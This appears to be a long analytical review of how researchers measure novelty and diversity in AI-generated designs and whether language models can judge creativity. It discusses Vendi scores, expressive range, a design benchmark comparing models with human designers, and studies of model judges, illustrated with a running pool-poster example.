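Writing offers a stricter test of calculated novelty, because researchers can search the complete training data of some open language models. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the n-gram novelty of phrases, which is how unexpected their wording was given trillions of words of training text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. They then asked 26 professional writers to judge selected expressions in passages of *New Yorker* fiction and passages by language models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found that it was novel and made sense both by itself and in context.

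Writers did not call the most statistically novel quarter of expressions creative in about 91% of their judgments. One of these expressions, by GPT-5, described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the expressions that writers did find creative had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses common words in a common order.

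The 91% partly reflects how rare creative expressions were overall. Writers called only about 7% of the preselected expressions novel, so even a good measure would have picked out many that weren't creative. N-gram novelty was still somewhat informative, since the odds that a writer would find an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in it. It may be useful for choosing which passages a person should read, but the person still has to judge whether they are creative.

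In the passages by the two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, the more unusual the wording was, the less often it suited its context. The human passages showed no such decline. If the same is true of images, a manager who ranks a model's twenty posters by calculated novelty and takes the top one may be choosing the least suitable one.

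## How alike are the designs that models produce?

One impressive poster is weak evidence about the model that made it. If forty pools ask the same model for a poster and all forty posters show lit windows, no pool manager can tell from one poster that the others look alike. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) make the same point about web pages in *Mine, Sample, Render*: a person who wants one good page usually doesn't want the page everybody else has.

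Small differences between the posters don't make them interesting. *oatmeal spice* (boristhebrave, 2026) describes a similar case, Kate Compton's example of ten thousand bowls of oatmeal that are all unique but still uninteresting.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which deals with text, distinguishes sameness within one model from sameness between models. One can occur without the other. For example, a model that draws only boiled eggs repeats itself, but its posters may look unlike any other model's.

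### Average distance and the Vendi score

The simplest measure of a set's diversity is average pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the similarity between two designs, averaged over every pair in the set.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose an alternative based on the way ecologists count species. The Vendi score estimates how many completely different designs would be as diverse as the set. It is 1 if all the designs are identical, and equals the number of designs if they have nothing in common. The researcher puts the similarities between n designs into a table with n rows and n columns, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how far the set is spread over separate patterns. If λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, then:

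Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two posters with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38, so the pair counts as little more than one poster. The next table compares sets of four posters. Two posters have a similarity of 1 if they share both colour and type of picture, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither.

| Four posters | Average distance | Vendi score |
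|---|---|---|
| Four blue photographs | 0 | 1 |
| Two blue photographs, two violet drawings | 0.67 | 2 |
| One blue photograph, one blue drawing, one violet photograph, one violet drawing | 0.67 | 2.83 |

Average distance gives the last two sets the same score, although one contains two designs and the other four. The Vendi score differs between them because it depends on whether colour and type of picture always change together.

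Average distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If twenty posters are split evenly among ten unrelated ideas, their average distance is 0.95. If each poster has its own unrelated idea, the average distance rises only to 1, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

A few unusual designs have little effect on the Vendi score. A set of twenty posters, with eighteen identical posters of a swimmer, one of a plate of eggs and one of a lit window, scores 1.48 if the three ideas have nothing in common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes versions with an adjustable "order". A low order gives more weight to rare items, and an infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. The same twenty posters score 1.95 at order 0.5 and 1.11 at infinite order, so a study should state which order it used.

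Every version of the Vendi score depends on how the researcher measures similarity. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) compared Vendi scores from several embeddings with people's judgments of which set of images was more diverse. The embedding that did best on one collection didn't do best on another, and all of them did worse when the sets differed only slightly. One embedding could detect near-identical images but struggled when the background changed and the animal in the picture stayed the same. Friedman and Dieng recommend using a measure of quality alongside the score.

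### Mapping a generator's range

Expressive range analysis shows which designs a generator favours, which a single number can't do. "Expressive" here refers to the range of things a generator can produce, not the mood they convey. Smith and Whitehead introduced the method in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010) to study a program that made levels for platform games.

*The Right Variety* (2023) describes the procedure, in which a researcher generates many levels, calculates two or more features of each, and plots them. For the pool, a researcher could generate 500 posters and plot how dark each one is against how much of the sheet its text covers. Posters of moonlit swimmers would probably cluster in one region, with any posters of lit windows at its dark edge. The researcher could then add "be bold" to the brief and plot another 500 to see whether the posters had spread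 out or had all moved together to a new cliché.

How alike designs appear depends on the features chosen to compare them. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers usually plot only two features, which limits what they can learn about how several interact. A plot of darkness against amount of text couldn't distinguish the lit window from an advertisement for paint that was equally dark and had as much text. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) describes "corner plots", which show many pairs of features side by side, but someone still has to choose the features.

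### Design Creativity Bench

Rusia and colleagues measured how similar designs were within and between models. They wrote 80 tasks, such as designing a dashboard for a queue of patients, and turned each into two briefs with the same goal and type of screen but different industries, brands and content. No brief specified a visual style. Fifteen models each produced an HTML page for every one of the 160 briefs, for a total of 2,400 designs.

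To compare two pages, a program divides each into segments, such as a navigation bar, a table or a panel. Two image models then convert a picture of each segment into embeddings. Because ordinary embeddings respond poorly to layout, the researchers trained an extra layer to adjust them, using pages they had edited. Training kept a segment's embedding close to the original when an edit changed only things such as wording, icons, colours or spacing, and pushed it further away when an edit deleted, reordered or rearranged parts.

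The program then matches similar segments on the two pages, giving more weight to those that are large or visible without scrolling. Segments with no good match count as differences. It compares the colour schemes separately:

similarity = 0.9 × layout similarity + 0.1 × colour similarity

The distinctiveness of a pair is 1 minus this similarity, and two of the benchmark's measures use it. "Originality" is the average distinctiveness between a model's designs and those of other companies' models for the same briefs, so it measures novelty with the other models' designs as the reference set. "Creative range" is the average distinctiveness between a model's own two designs for each task, which measures diversity. The third measure, appropriateness, is the share of the brief's yes/no criteria that a design meets.

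| | Originality | Creative range | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.637 | 0.628 | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| Average of fifteen models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| Human designs | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

Every model did well on appropriateness, but none came close to the human figure for originality or creative range. GPT-6 Astra came first on originality and last on creative range. It apparently uses its own recognisable style for most clients. Across the fifteen models, the rankings for originality and creative range were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.13.

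GPT-6 Astra also came first in the benchmark's overall ranking, because originality counts nine times as much as creative range. Rusia and colleagues justify this weighting by imagining a person who wants a design unlike a typical AI-generated one. They estimate from public usage figures that a typical AI-generated design has only about a 10% chance of coming from the person's own model. The weighting makes sense for someone who needs one page, but an agency that uses a single model for all its clients should care much more about range. If the two measures had equal weight, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be the most diverse of the fifteen models and GPT-6 Astra would rank far lower.

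The similarity score is reasonably good. When three reviewers judged which of two pairs of designs was more alike, the score matched their majority choice in 82.5% of cases, and the reviewers matched one another in 85%. The researchers used those same cases to choose the scoring method, which inflates the 82.5% figure. On a separate set of 100 pairs, the score rated a pair that reviewers called a repeat as more alike than one they called distinct 85% of the time. But the trained layers make many mistakes on single segments. In about 27% of tests, they rated a rearranged segment as closer to the original than one with only superficial changes.

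### What the human figures compare

The human originality figure of 0.764 is the average distance between human designs and model designs. It doesn't measure how much the human designs differ from one another. If every designer drew a lit window and every model drew a moonlit swimmer, the designers would score very well on originality even though they all had the same idea. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the models' designs are closer to one another than to the human designs.

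The creative range figures also have a problem, because each model produced both designs in a pair, while the two designs in a human pair may have come from different people. Rusia and colleagues don't state whether one designer made both, but they report that several designers contributed and that the human set doesn't measure how much any one designer repeats. The human figure of 0.902 may therefore largely reflect differences between people. A fairer comparison would have one designer answer both paired briefs, or compare two designers with two different models, each answering one of the briefs.

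Another result suggests that the models repeat themselves. When a model designed pages for two unrelated tasks, their average distinctiveness was 0.811, below the human figure for two versions of the same task. On average, then, a model's pages for different tasks, such as a dashboard and a settings page, had more in common than two human versions of the same page. Differences between designers may explain part of this gap too, but they don't easily explain why a model's pages for unrelated tasks are so similar.

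The designers also adapted work from public libraries such as Behance, so some of their variety came from those libraries. The models received no references, weren't asked for variety, and ran with default sampling settings. Because the designers and models worked differently, the comparison can't show that people have more varied ideas. The adapted designs also may not be very original in the ordinary sense, since the ideas may be someone else's.

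The scoring could also favour the human designs because it calculates layout similarity by dividing by the larger of the two pages' total weights. If one page has a total of 2 and the other 4, their layout similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if every segment on the first has an exact match on the second. Human pages built with many more or fewer nested boxes than the models' pages would look more distinctive for that reason alone.

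The score also leaves out much of what designers do. The researchers trained it to disregard changes in graphics and type size, and colour counts for only 10%. Two websites with the same layout would score as nearly the same design, even if one had the lit window as its main picture and the other had a field of tulips. This is sensible for finding reused templates, but a website's originality may lie in its pictures or lettering.

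Missing requirements can also raise a model's originality score. Rusia and colleagues later tested eighteen more models, including Seed 1.6 Flash, which scored 0.810 for originality, above the human figure, but met only 73.7% of the criteria. Across all 33 models, originality and appropriateness correlate at about −0.88, so models that missed more requirements generally scored higher for originality. Among the initial fifteen, the correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.28, so missed requirements don't explain why GPT-6 Astra came first.

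To test whether the models converge because each brief has only one sensible answer, the researchers listed 51 workable layouts for a clinic's staff-access screen. The list shows that even a fairly restrictive brief leaves plenty of choice. They also calculated that two designers would choose the same layout only 3% of the time, but this figure relies on a language model's estimates of how likely each layout was, so it isn't evidence of what designers would do.

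All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI products for interface design and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models produce repetitive interfaces. The method is published, however, so others can check many of the details.

### Other evidence of sameness

Triaridis and colleagues generated ten web pages for each of 100 briefs. GPT-5.5's sets had an average Vendi score of 2.45 when the researchers compared screenshots and 2.16 when they compared page structure, so ten pages were about as varied as two or three completely different ones. Sets of ten pictures by GPT Image 2 scored 2.16 or 2.37, depending on the embedding. These scores have no human baseline, and some of the sameness came from the briefs. Each web brief supplied the text and images, and the picture briefs specified the subject, such as a cat curled up beside a teddy bear. In *It's Never Too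 Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) also report surprisingly little variation when they ran two older image models repeatedly on one prompt.

*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared five interface tools on 24 tasks. Across pairs of tools, the average visual distance ranged from 0.119 to 0.151 and the average layout distance from 0.181 to 0.211, while colour distance varied more. The paper concludes that the tools converge in appearance and layout, but the narrow ranges show only that the pairs are about equally far apart. Without human designs or unrelated pages for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the overall average visual distance of 0.137 is small.

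Websites were already becoming more alike before generative models. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goree and others, which found that layout distance between websites had fallen by more than 30% since 2007, largely because developers adopted shared tools such as Bootstrap. Models trained on websites from that period would have learned from many similar layouts.

Pictures that start from different prompts can become alike when one model draws a picture, another describes it, and the first draws a new picture from the description, in a repeating loop. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran 700 such loops for 100 rounds each, using 100 varied starting prompts at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions. One loop began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved to people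 in a library and ended with a luxurious red room. Many others ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palaces or city streets at night, which the researchers call "visual elevator music".

They report that the loops converged on just twelve motifs, but that number is doubtful. It comes from a clustering method that groups similar descriptions and estimates the number of groups. The method mostly found between 15 and 20 groups when applied to each level of randomness separately, but twelve when applied to all 700 endings. Combining collections can't reduce the number of motifs they contain, so the method probably used broader categories for the larger collection. Some of the twelve are very broad, such as "sports and action imagery".

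The set-up may also have encouraged drift. The describing model had to write in "vivid, artistic terms" and in no more than fifty words, which favours dramatic scenery and discards detail. Nothing in the loop preserved the original request, whereas a designer revising a poster can check it against the brief. Hintze and colleagues note that stories and pictures also drift towards familiar forms when people pass them along a chain.

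Similar drift occurs with other models. Hintze and colleagues got the same kind of endings from sixteen combinations of older image and description models. In *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), a loop with GPT-4o's image generator settled on a dog in a frame. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive pictures were usually very similar from the second round on. That shows how quickly a loop settles, but not whether loops that start differently end in the same place.

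### Why do the designs converge?

Hintze and colleagues suspect that models' outputs are alike because the training data may contain too many stock photographs and tourist pictures. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on different collections.

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) traces the similarity to a later stage of training, in which developers train image models to produce pictures that people prefer. This training usually rewards each picture separately. If pictures of moonlit swimmers receive an average reward of 7.1 and pictures of lit windows 7.0, a model gets the highest average reward by drawing only swimmers, so a tiny difference in popularity can eliminate a good alternative. The paper proposes grouping a model's pictures for each prompt and giving extra reward to those in the smaller groups.

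Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness of language models back to the base model, before any preference training. In Rusia and colleagues' summary, the problem may begin with the basic training goal of making the training text as probable as possible. If so, changing preference training may not be enough to fix it. The evidence on preference training is mixed. Fortier and colleagues describe research in which it reduced the diversity of text, but also a study in which preference-trained models did better than base models once quality was taken into account. Most of this research concerns text, so it may not apply fully to design.

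*Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) found that one internal signal in image models, the average of the model's features across the whole picture, becomes almost the same early in generation, whatever random noise the model starts from. This limits how much the finished pictures can differ. Weakening the signal in the early steps produced more variety with little loss of quality. Harrington and colleagues increased variety by adjusting the starting noise. Both results show where variety disappears during generation, but not why training made the models behave this way, so they are compatible with the other explanations.

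Users also affect how alike the designs are. In a comparison by Kreminski (2025), pictures of a "cat pirate" mostly show the model's stereotype, while pictures from more detailed prompts differ much more. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, argue that people who can't code leave many choices to the model and then accept the first result because that is easy. They want tools to present these choices to users, with alternatives, before building the page. They base this argument on a review of 63 sources and trials of six tools, and didn't measure whether users' websites became more alike.

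### Does asking for variety help?

Asking for variety helps, but how much depends on the method. Triaridis and colleagues had three image models each make ten pictures for each of fifty captions. In one condition, a language model rewrote the caption ten separate times, and in another, it planned ten different versions together. The table gives the average Vendi scores with one of the two embeddings they used.

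| Instructions | GPT Image 2 | MAI-Image-2.5 | FLUX.2-flex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 2.16 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Ten separate rewrites | 3.19 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Ten versions planned together | 4.32 | 4.55 | 4.44 |
| Randomly chosen features added | 6.73 | 6.68 | 6.77 |

Separate rewrites reduced variety for one of the three models, perhaps because the language model kept adding the same details. Planning the versions together worked better, since the language model could avoid repeating details.

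The researchers' own method worked best. A language model compares real examples and lists the ways they differ. A program then chooses a random combination of these features, taking into account how often they occur together. For the pool, the list might include a view from above, a single colour or a headline at the edge of the sheet. The generator has to use the chosen features, so its own tendencies affect the design less. On web pages, the method raised GPT-5.5's screenshot score from 2.45 to as much as 4.12.

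Some of the added variety may be in content rather than design. The lists for pictures included features such as "a child holding an ice cream", and adding a child to a picture of a cat changes what the picture shows. The method's variety also comes from existing work, so it is better suited to avoiding a model's clichés than to finding an idea nobody has used.

Attempts to increase variety can also reduce quality. Triaridis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra design twenty working folding chairs in 3D. When it designed each chair in a separate session, the chairs were much alike and had an average quality score of 82.35. When it had to make each chair different from the previous ones in one long session, variety rose but quality fell to 70.80. Designs based on randomly chosen features were the most varied and scored 83.55 for quality. The long session may itself have lowered quality, so the added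 variety was not necessarily the cause. The test also covered only one kind of object, and the judges were AI agents.

Another approach is to give a model examples to work from. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) supplies a screenshot of a real website and has the model follow its colours, typefaces, spacing and buttons, because language models otherwise tend to produce similar-looking sites. The designers in Rusia and colleagues' study also worked from examples. Giving the fifteen models the same examples would show how much of the gap between human and machine designs comes from them.

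## Can a model judge creativity in place of people?

A language model that can read images might be faster and cheaper than a panel of designers, and might distinguish a good idea from a fault, which calculated distances can't be used to do. The pool's manager could upload all twenty posters, ask for a creativity score from 1 to 5 for each, and have the scores within a minute. Researchers test such a model by having it score designs that people have already rated and calculating how well the two sets of scores correlate.

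Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, had six models judge the creativity of images from two collections. One contained 992 pictures that the image generator DALL-E 3 had made from participants' short lists of words. Three trained raters had scored each picture from 1 to 5. The other contained 1,500 sketches in which people had turned an incomplete shape into a drawing, with scores from about fifty trained raters. The models saw one image at a time, without any examples of human ratings.

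| Correlation with human ratings | Generated images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Edge density (no model) | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The correlations for generated images are better than they look, because error in the human ratings keeps any judge from reaching 1. The three raters had a reliability of 0.66. If that is the reliability of their average rating, the highest correlation to expect from any judge is √0.66, or about 0.81.

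The models differed much more on the sketches, and even a single model's results varied with the task. GLM-5v Turbo's correlation was 0.66 for drawings that began from one shape and 0.36 for drawings that began from another. So a model's good result on one kind of design is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

### Does the judge respond to the idea or to the detail?

The last row of the table shows edge density, a simple calculation of the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. It rises with the number of lines in a picture. On the sketches, edge density agreed with people better than five of the six models did, although it doesn't measure what anyone drew.

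A model could therefore match human ratings of sketches just by rewarding detail. To check for this, Orwig and Beaty calculated partial correlations, which measure the agreement that remains after removing whatever edge density predicts:

partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between the judge and people, b is the correlation between the judge and edge density, and c is the correlation between people and edge density. For Gemini 3 Flash on the sketches, a is 0.68 and c is 0.64. A value of about 0.47 for b gives the reported partial correlation of 0.56.

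Controlling for the amount of detail, measured by a count of edges, made almost no difference on generated images, where the partial correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. On sketches they ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.56 for Gemini. Gemini's scores evidently reflected something besides the amount of detail, while GPT-5.4 Mini's scores added little information beyond the edge count.

Like subtracting liking from originality ratings, this control can remove part of the originality itself, because some original ideas need more lines. It also doesn't account for other kinds of finish, such as soft shading or convincing depth.

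Another result casts doubt on how much the models' scores depended on the ideas in the sketches. The researchers had three of the models write out their reasoning, then compared each model's identification of the drawing with what people saw. The models identified the drawing at least partly in 65% of cases. Their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.49 when they named the object correctly and at 0.43 when they got it wrong. For the 82 drawings that people couldn't identify either, the correlation was 0.55.

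Orwig and Beaty suggest that models and people both rely on composition and elaboration when a drawing is ambiguous. That is plausible, but the figure of 0.43 is more troubling. The models were instructed to judge the originality of the idea, and a model that mistakes a whale for a shoe can't do that, so much of the agreement must have come from something else. People may rate sketches in much the same way, in which case the model is reproducing a weakness of the human ratings.

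### Does written reasoning help?

Writing out their reasoning before answering didn't help three models judge creativity. Across two collections, it changed their correlation with human ratings by between +0.012 and −0.075. Qwen 3.6 Plus got worse on both collections, and the other two models hardly changed.

One model's scores with and without reasoning correlated at between 0.51 and 0.76, so turning reasoning on reordered many designs, but it did not bring the order closer to people's. Because a poster's score may depend on this setting, a team that uses a model judge should keep it fixed.

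Orwig and Beaty argue that the reasoning is still useful as an explanation. They removed all the digits from it and had another model predict the scores from the remaining text, without the images. Those predictions correlated with the original scores at 0.82. They take this as evidence that the reasoning isn't just a justification for a score the model had already produced. But such a justification would also make the score easy to predict, so the test can't rule this out.

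In the models' reasoning, about 12% of the sentences on generated images concerned quality, such as rendering and composition, compared with 3% on sketches. A model's score tended to be higher relative to the human rating the more it wrote about quality, and lower the more it wrote about originality. This is consistent with models giving generated images extra credit for polish.

### Right within each group and wrong between them

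A larger problem in the same study is that every model rated the generated images above the sketches on average, while people preferred the sketches. People gave the images an average of 2.39 and the sketches 2.95. The models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63 for the images and from 1.79 to 2.19 for the sketches.

This can happen even when a judge ranks the designs in each group perfectly. Suppose the pool's staff draw three rough posters, a model generates three polished ones, and both people and a model judge rate all six.

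| Poster | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rough A | 3 | 1 |
| Rough B | 4 | 2 |
| Rough C | 5 | 3 |
| Polished A | 2 | 3 |
| Polished B | 3 | 4 |
| Polished C | 4 | 5 |

Among the rough posters, and separately among the polished ones, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's is exactly 1. But people give the rough posters an average of 4 and the polished ones 3, while the judge gives the rough ones 2 and the polished ones 4. Across all six posters, the correlation is only 0.13. Adding a constant to every score the judge gives a group doesn't change the correlation within that group, so high correlations within both groups can't show which group is more creative.

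The reversal in the real data is less certain than in this example. Different people rated the two collections, under different instructions, so their average ratings aren't directly comparable. The models also received different instructions for each collection. The study does show that the models rated polished images higher than people did, and rough sketches lower. Orwig and Beaty suggest that models may give lower ratings to visually simple images, or higher ratings to images that resemble what models produce.

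A model judge that is influenced by finish can bias comparisons between human and machine designs, because the two groups often differ in finish. Researchers can check for this bias by having one panel rate a mixed sample from both groups and comparing its ratings with the judge's. If the judge rates the machine designs one point higher than the human designs, and the panel rates them half a point lower, the judge favours the machine designs by a point and a half relative to the panel.

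### Why agreement varies from task to task

Model judges look very good in some studies and poor in others, partly because the items being judged differ more in some collections than in others. Hou, Kovashka and Li (2025), in *Leveraging Large Models for Evaluating Novel Content*, collected ratings from 25 online workers for each of 100 advertisements. They asked three small open models to rate each advertisement 25 times and averaged the answers. These averages correlated with the workers' averages at 0.65 to 0.72 for creativity and 0.71 to 0.82 for originality.

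They also asked models to pick the more creative of two advertisements. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. But the test included only pairs whose average human ratings differed by more than half a point on a three-point scale. That left 938 of the 4,950 possible pairs and excluded all the close choices a client might face.

A judge's correlation with human ratings falls when the designs vary less, even if its errors stay the same size. A judge with a correlation of 0.68 on a varied collection would reach only about 0.42 on designs that vary half as much, and 0.23 on designs that vary a quarter as much. A judge that easily separates very different designs may therefore be of little use for choosing among twenty similar ones.

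Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in the text-only study *Creativity Benchmark*, tested model judges on much closer contests. Sixteen language models wrote customer insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands, and 678 marketing professionals made 11,012 choices between pairs of responses. Three model judges then assessed the same pairs under three sets of instructions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed with the order.

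Correlations between the model judges' rankings of the sixteen models and the professionals' rankings ranged from 0.041 to 0.629. Only five of the 27 correlations exceeded 0.5, which a single correlation would reach by chance about one time in twenty. Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges must not replace expert review.

Their data support a weaker conclusion, because the professionals barely distinguished between the models. Their top-ranked model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. For a single type of task, the gap between the highest and lowest Bradley-Terry strengths was usually below 0.3. If the comparisons were evenly distributed, each model took part in about 460 per type, and sixteen equally good models would show a gap of roughly 0.3 by chance. Some of the professionals' rankings may therefore be mostly noise, which no judge could match. The ranking for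 wild ideas probably isn't mostly noise, since Claude 4 Sonnet's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with it under all three sets of instructions.

Model judges can also fail because they don't apply the same standards as a human panel. In *CreBench* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2025), secondary-school students and AI systems worked on four design problems, such as getting cargo across a river. Three experts in educational creativity trained together and then scored each solution on twelve indicators of the idea, the process and the finished drawing. GPT-4V's scores had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the experts' scores, and 0.16 for the originality of the idea.

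The researchers then trained a small open model on half of the solutions. On the other half, its scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.21 for the untrained model, so a model can apparently learn a particular panel's standards. The correlation was much higher for ideas (0.84) than for finished drawings (0.40). Training and testing involved the same four problems and the same experts, so the gain may not carry over to posters.

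Even the figures for drawings are partly a result of combining the four problems. The trained model's correlation for the novelty of the drawing was 0.43 overall but 0.41, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36 on the individual problems. Combining problems can raise the correlation if one problem tends to get higher scores and the model has learned which one. This is the opposite of the error with the rough and polished posters, and reporting each group separately reveals both errors.

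These studies also differ in what they count as agreement. Hou and colleagues and Xue and colleagues compared scores for individual designs, while Bhat and colleagues compared rankings of the models that produced the responses. A judge could score many designs wrongly and still rank the models correctly, because errors on separate designs tend to cancel out. It could also score individual designs fairly accurately but rank the models wrongly, if it consistently scores one model's style slightly too high.

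### Is a model as good as another person?

Researchers often claim that a model judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim about generated pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. Five annotators with design training compared 100 pairs of pictures for each type of object, choosing the more creative one in shape, material, surface texture and overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B then judged the same pairs.

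On overall creativity, two annotators' rankings correlated at 0.65 on average, and Gemini's ranking correlated with the annotators' combined ranking at 0.68. But these are different comparisons. A combined ranking contains less error than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. If r is the average correlation between two annotators, the expected correlation between one further annotator and the average of n others is:

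r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.65 and five annotators, the formula gives 0.77. The next table compares the judges with such a sixth person. The third column is approximate because the formula assumes that all the annotators are equally reliable and treats rank correlations as ordinary ones.

| | Two annotators | Expected for a sixth annotator | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
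| Shape | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Gemini was about as good as a sixth annotator on shape and material, better on texture and worse on overall creativity. Gemma matched a sixth annotator only on texture. These results are respectable, but the collection was fairly easy to judge because the researchers chose pictures that covered different levels of creativity. Five of the 25 pictures of each object were ordinary ones, included as the least creative examples.

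A model also can't replace the variety of opinion on a panel. Hou and colleagues asked models to predict whether people would disagree a little, a moderate amount or a lot about each advertisement's creativity. The predictions had almost no relation to the actual spread of ratings, and one model chose the middle option every time. When a model was asked 25 times, the spread of its answers didn't predict human disagreement either. A model might correctly predict an average of 4 for the lit window without any sign that only half the designers would love it.

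### Tests that reward the wrong thing

A test of model judges can itself be faulty. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined the first version of their own test, TasteBench. It had 250 pairs of items from visual design, branding, books and technology. Three experts chose the better item in each pair based on craft, coherence and fit with the brief. Originality was not a criterion, so TasteBench is more relevant to design judgment than to creativity.

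The researchers found that they had usually put the better item first. A rule that always chose the first item scored 0.956, and one based on telltale words in the filenames scored 0.912. The five models in the study scored between 0.948 and 0.972.

The researchers shuffled the order of the items before testing the models, so the models hadn't simply picked the first one. The better item came first in about 47% of pairs. Clues in the filenames could still have helped any model that received the filenames.

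The pairs were also too easy. All three experts agreed on 247 of the 250, whereas two designers comparing app screens in Peng and colleagues' study agreed only 62% of the time. All five models scored a perfect 1.0 on branding, books and technology, so those areas didn't distinguish between them. On the 80 visual pairs, the best model got 73 right and the worst 67. Wu and colleagues say that small gaps between the models could be due to chance and that a perfect score by every model should count as "unmeasured", which is a sensible rule. Harder pairs would bring back the disagreement between experts that the first version mostly avoided.

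A model's judgement can depend on the order of the designs it compares. In Luo and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured whichever description came first. If a test usually puts the better design first, a model with this bias will look more accurate than it is. Showing every pair in both orders, as Bhat and colleagues did, reveals the bias.

### When the score chooses or shapes the design

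Developers use judges to measure existing designs. They also use them to choose among a model's designs or to change what the model produces, and a judge's errors then affect the designs themselves.

Choosing among designs is the safer use of a model judge. Suppose a judge picks the best of twenty posters, and both its scores and people's ratings follow bell curves. People will rate the chosen poster, on average, 1.87 × r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings. The gain is 1.27 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.68, about two-thirds of what a perfect judge would achieve, and 0.54 at a correlation of 0.29. Even a mediocre judge does better on average than picking at random, provided its correlation was measured on similar posters.

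Han and colleagues had Gemma 3 compare 5,000 pairs of generated pictures, then trained a much smaller model, CREward, to predict Gemma 3's choices. CREward's rankings correlated with the human annotators' at 0.61 for overall creativity. It picked the top 30 of 1,500 pictures for each type of creativity, and an industrial designer based sketches of handbags and vases on some of them. The study had no comparison set of randomly chosen pictures, so it can't show that CREward's picks were better sources of inspiration than random ones.

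They also used CREward to adjust an image generator. For each training picture, the generator tries to minimise:

loss = −(creativity score) + 0.1 × (ordinary training loss)

A higher creativity score lowers the loss. The ordinary training loss limits how far the generator can stray, because it rises if the generator gets worse at its original task of removing noise from pictures. This training produces a set of "sliders" that a user can turn up to get, for example, a more unusual texture.

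The sliders seemed to work on twenty new kinds of object. For texture, Gemma 3 judged the adjusted picture more creative than the original in nearly every case. Gemma 3 had also supplied the choices that trained the score, so this result shows only that the adjusted generator produced pictures that Gemma 3 rates as creative. No people checked whether they agreed with its ratings. For shape, adding a phrase such as "creative spiral shape" to the request did better than the slider.

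Nearly all of CREward's training pictures came from prompts that already described a conventional idea of creativity, such as a chair in "jelly-like material" or "galaxy-inspired color". If the model learned to recognise these looks, generators optimised for its score will produce more of them. Han and colleagues also warn that CREward favours novelty over value and can give high scores to pictures that make little sense. They recommend using it with a separate measure of value.

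Onishi, Makino and colleagues (2026) show in *Creative Product Design under Brand Image Constraints* that a creativity score can be incomplete. They had several systems redesign 50 existing products and brands, including cars, drinks and film characters. In one system, a model criticised each picture on qualities such as originality, rewrote the prompt and tried again for fifteen rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the results from 1 to 5 for novelty (N) and usefulness (U). The combined score, 2NU / (N + U), penalises imbalance, so scores of 5 and 1 give 1.67 instead of their ordinary average of 3.

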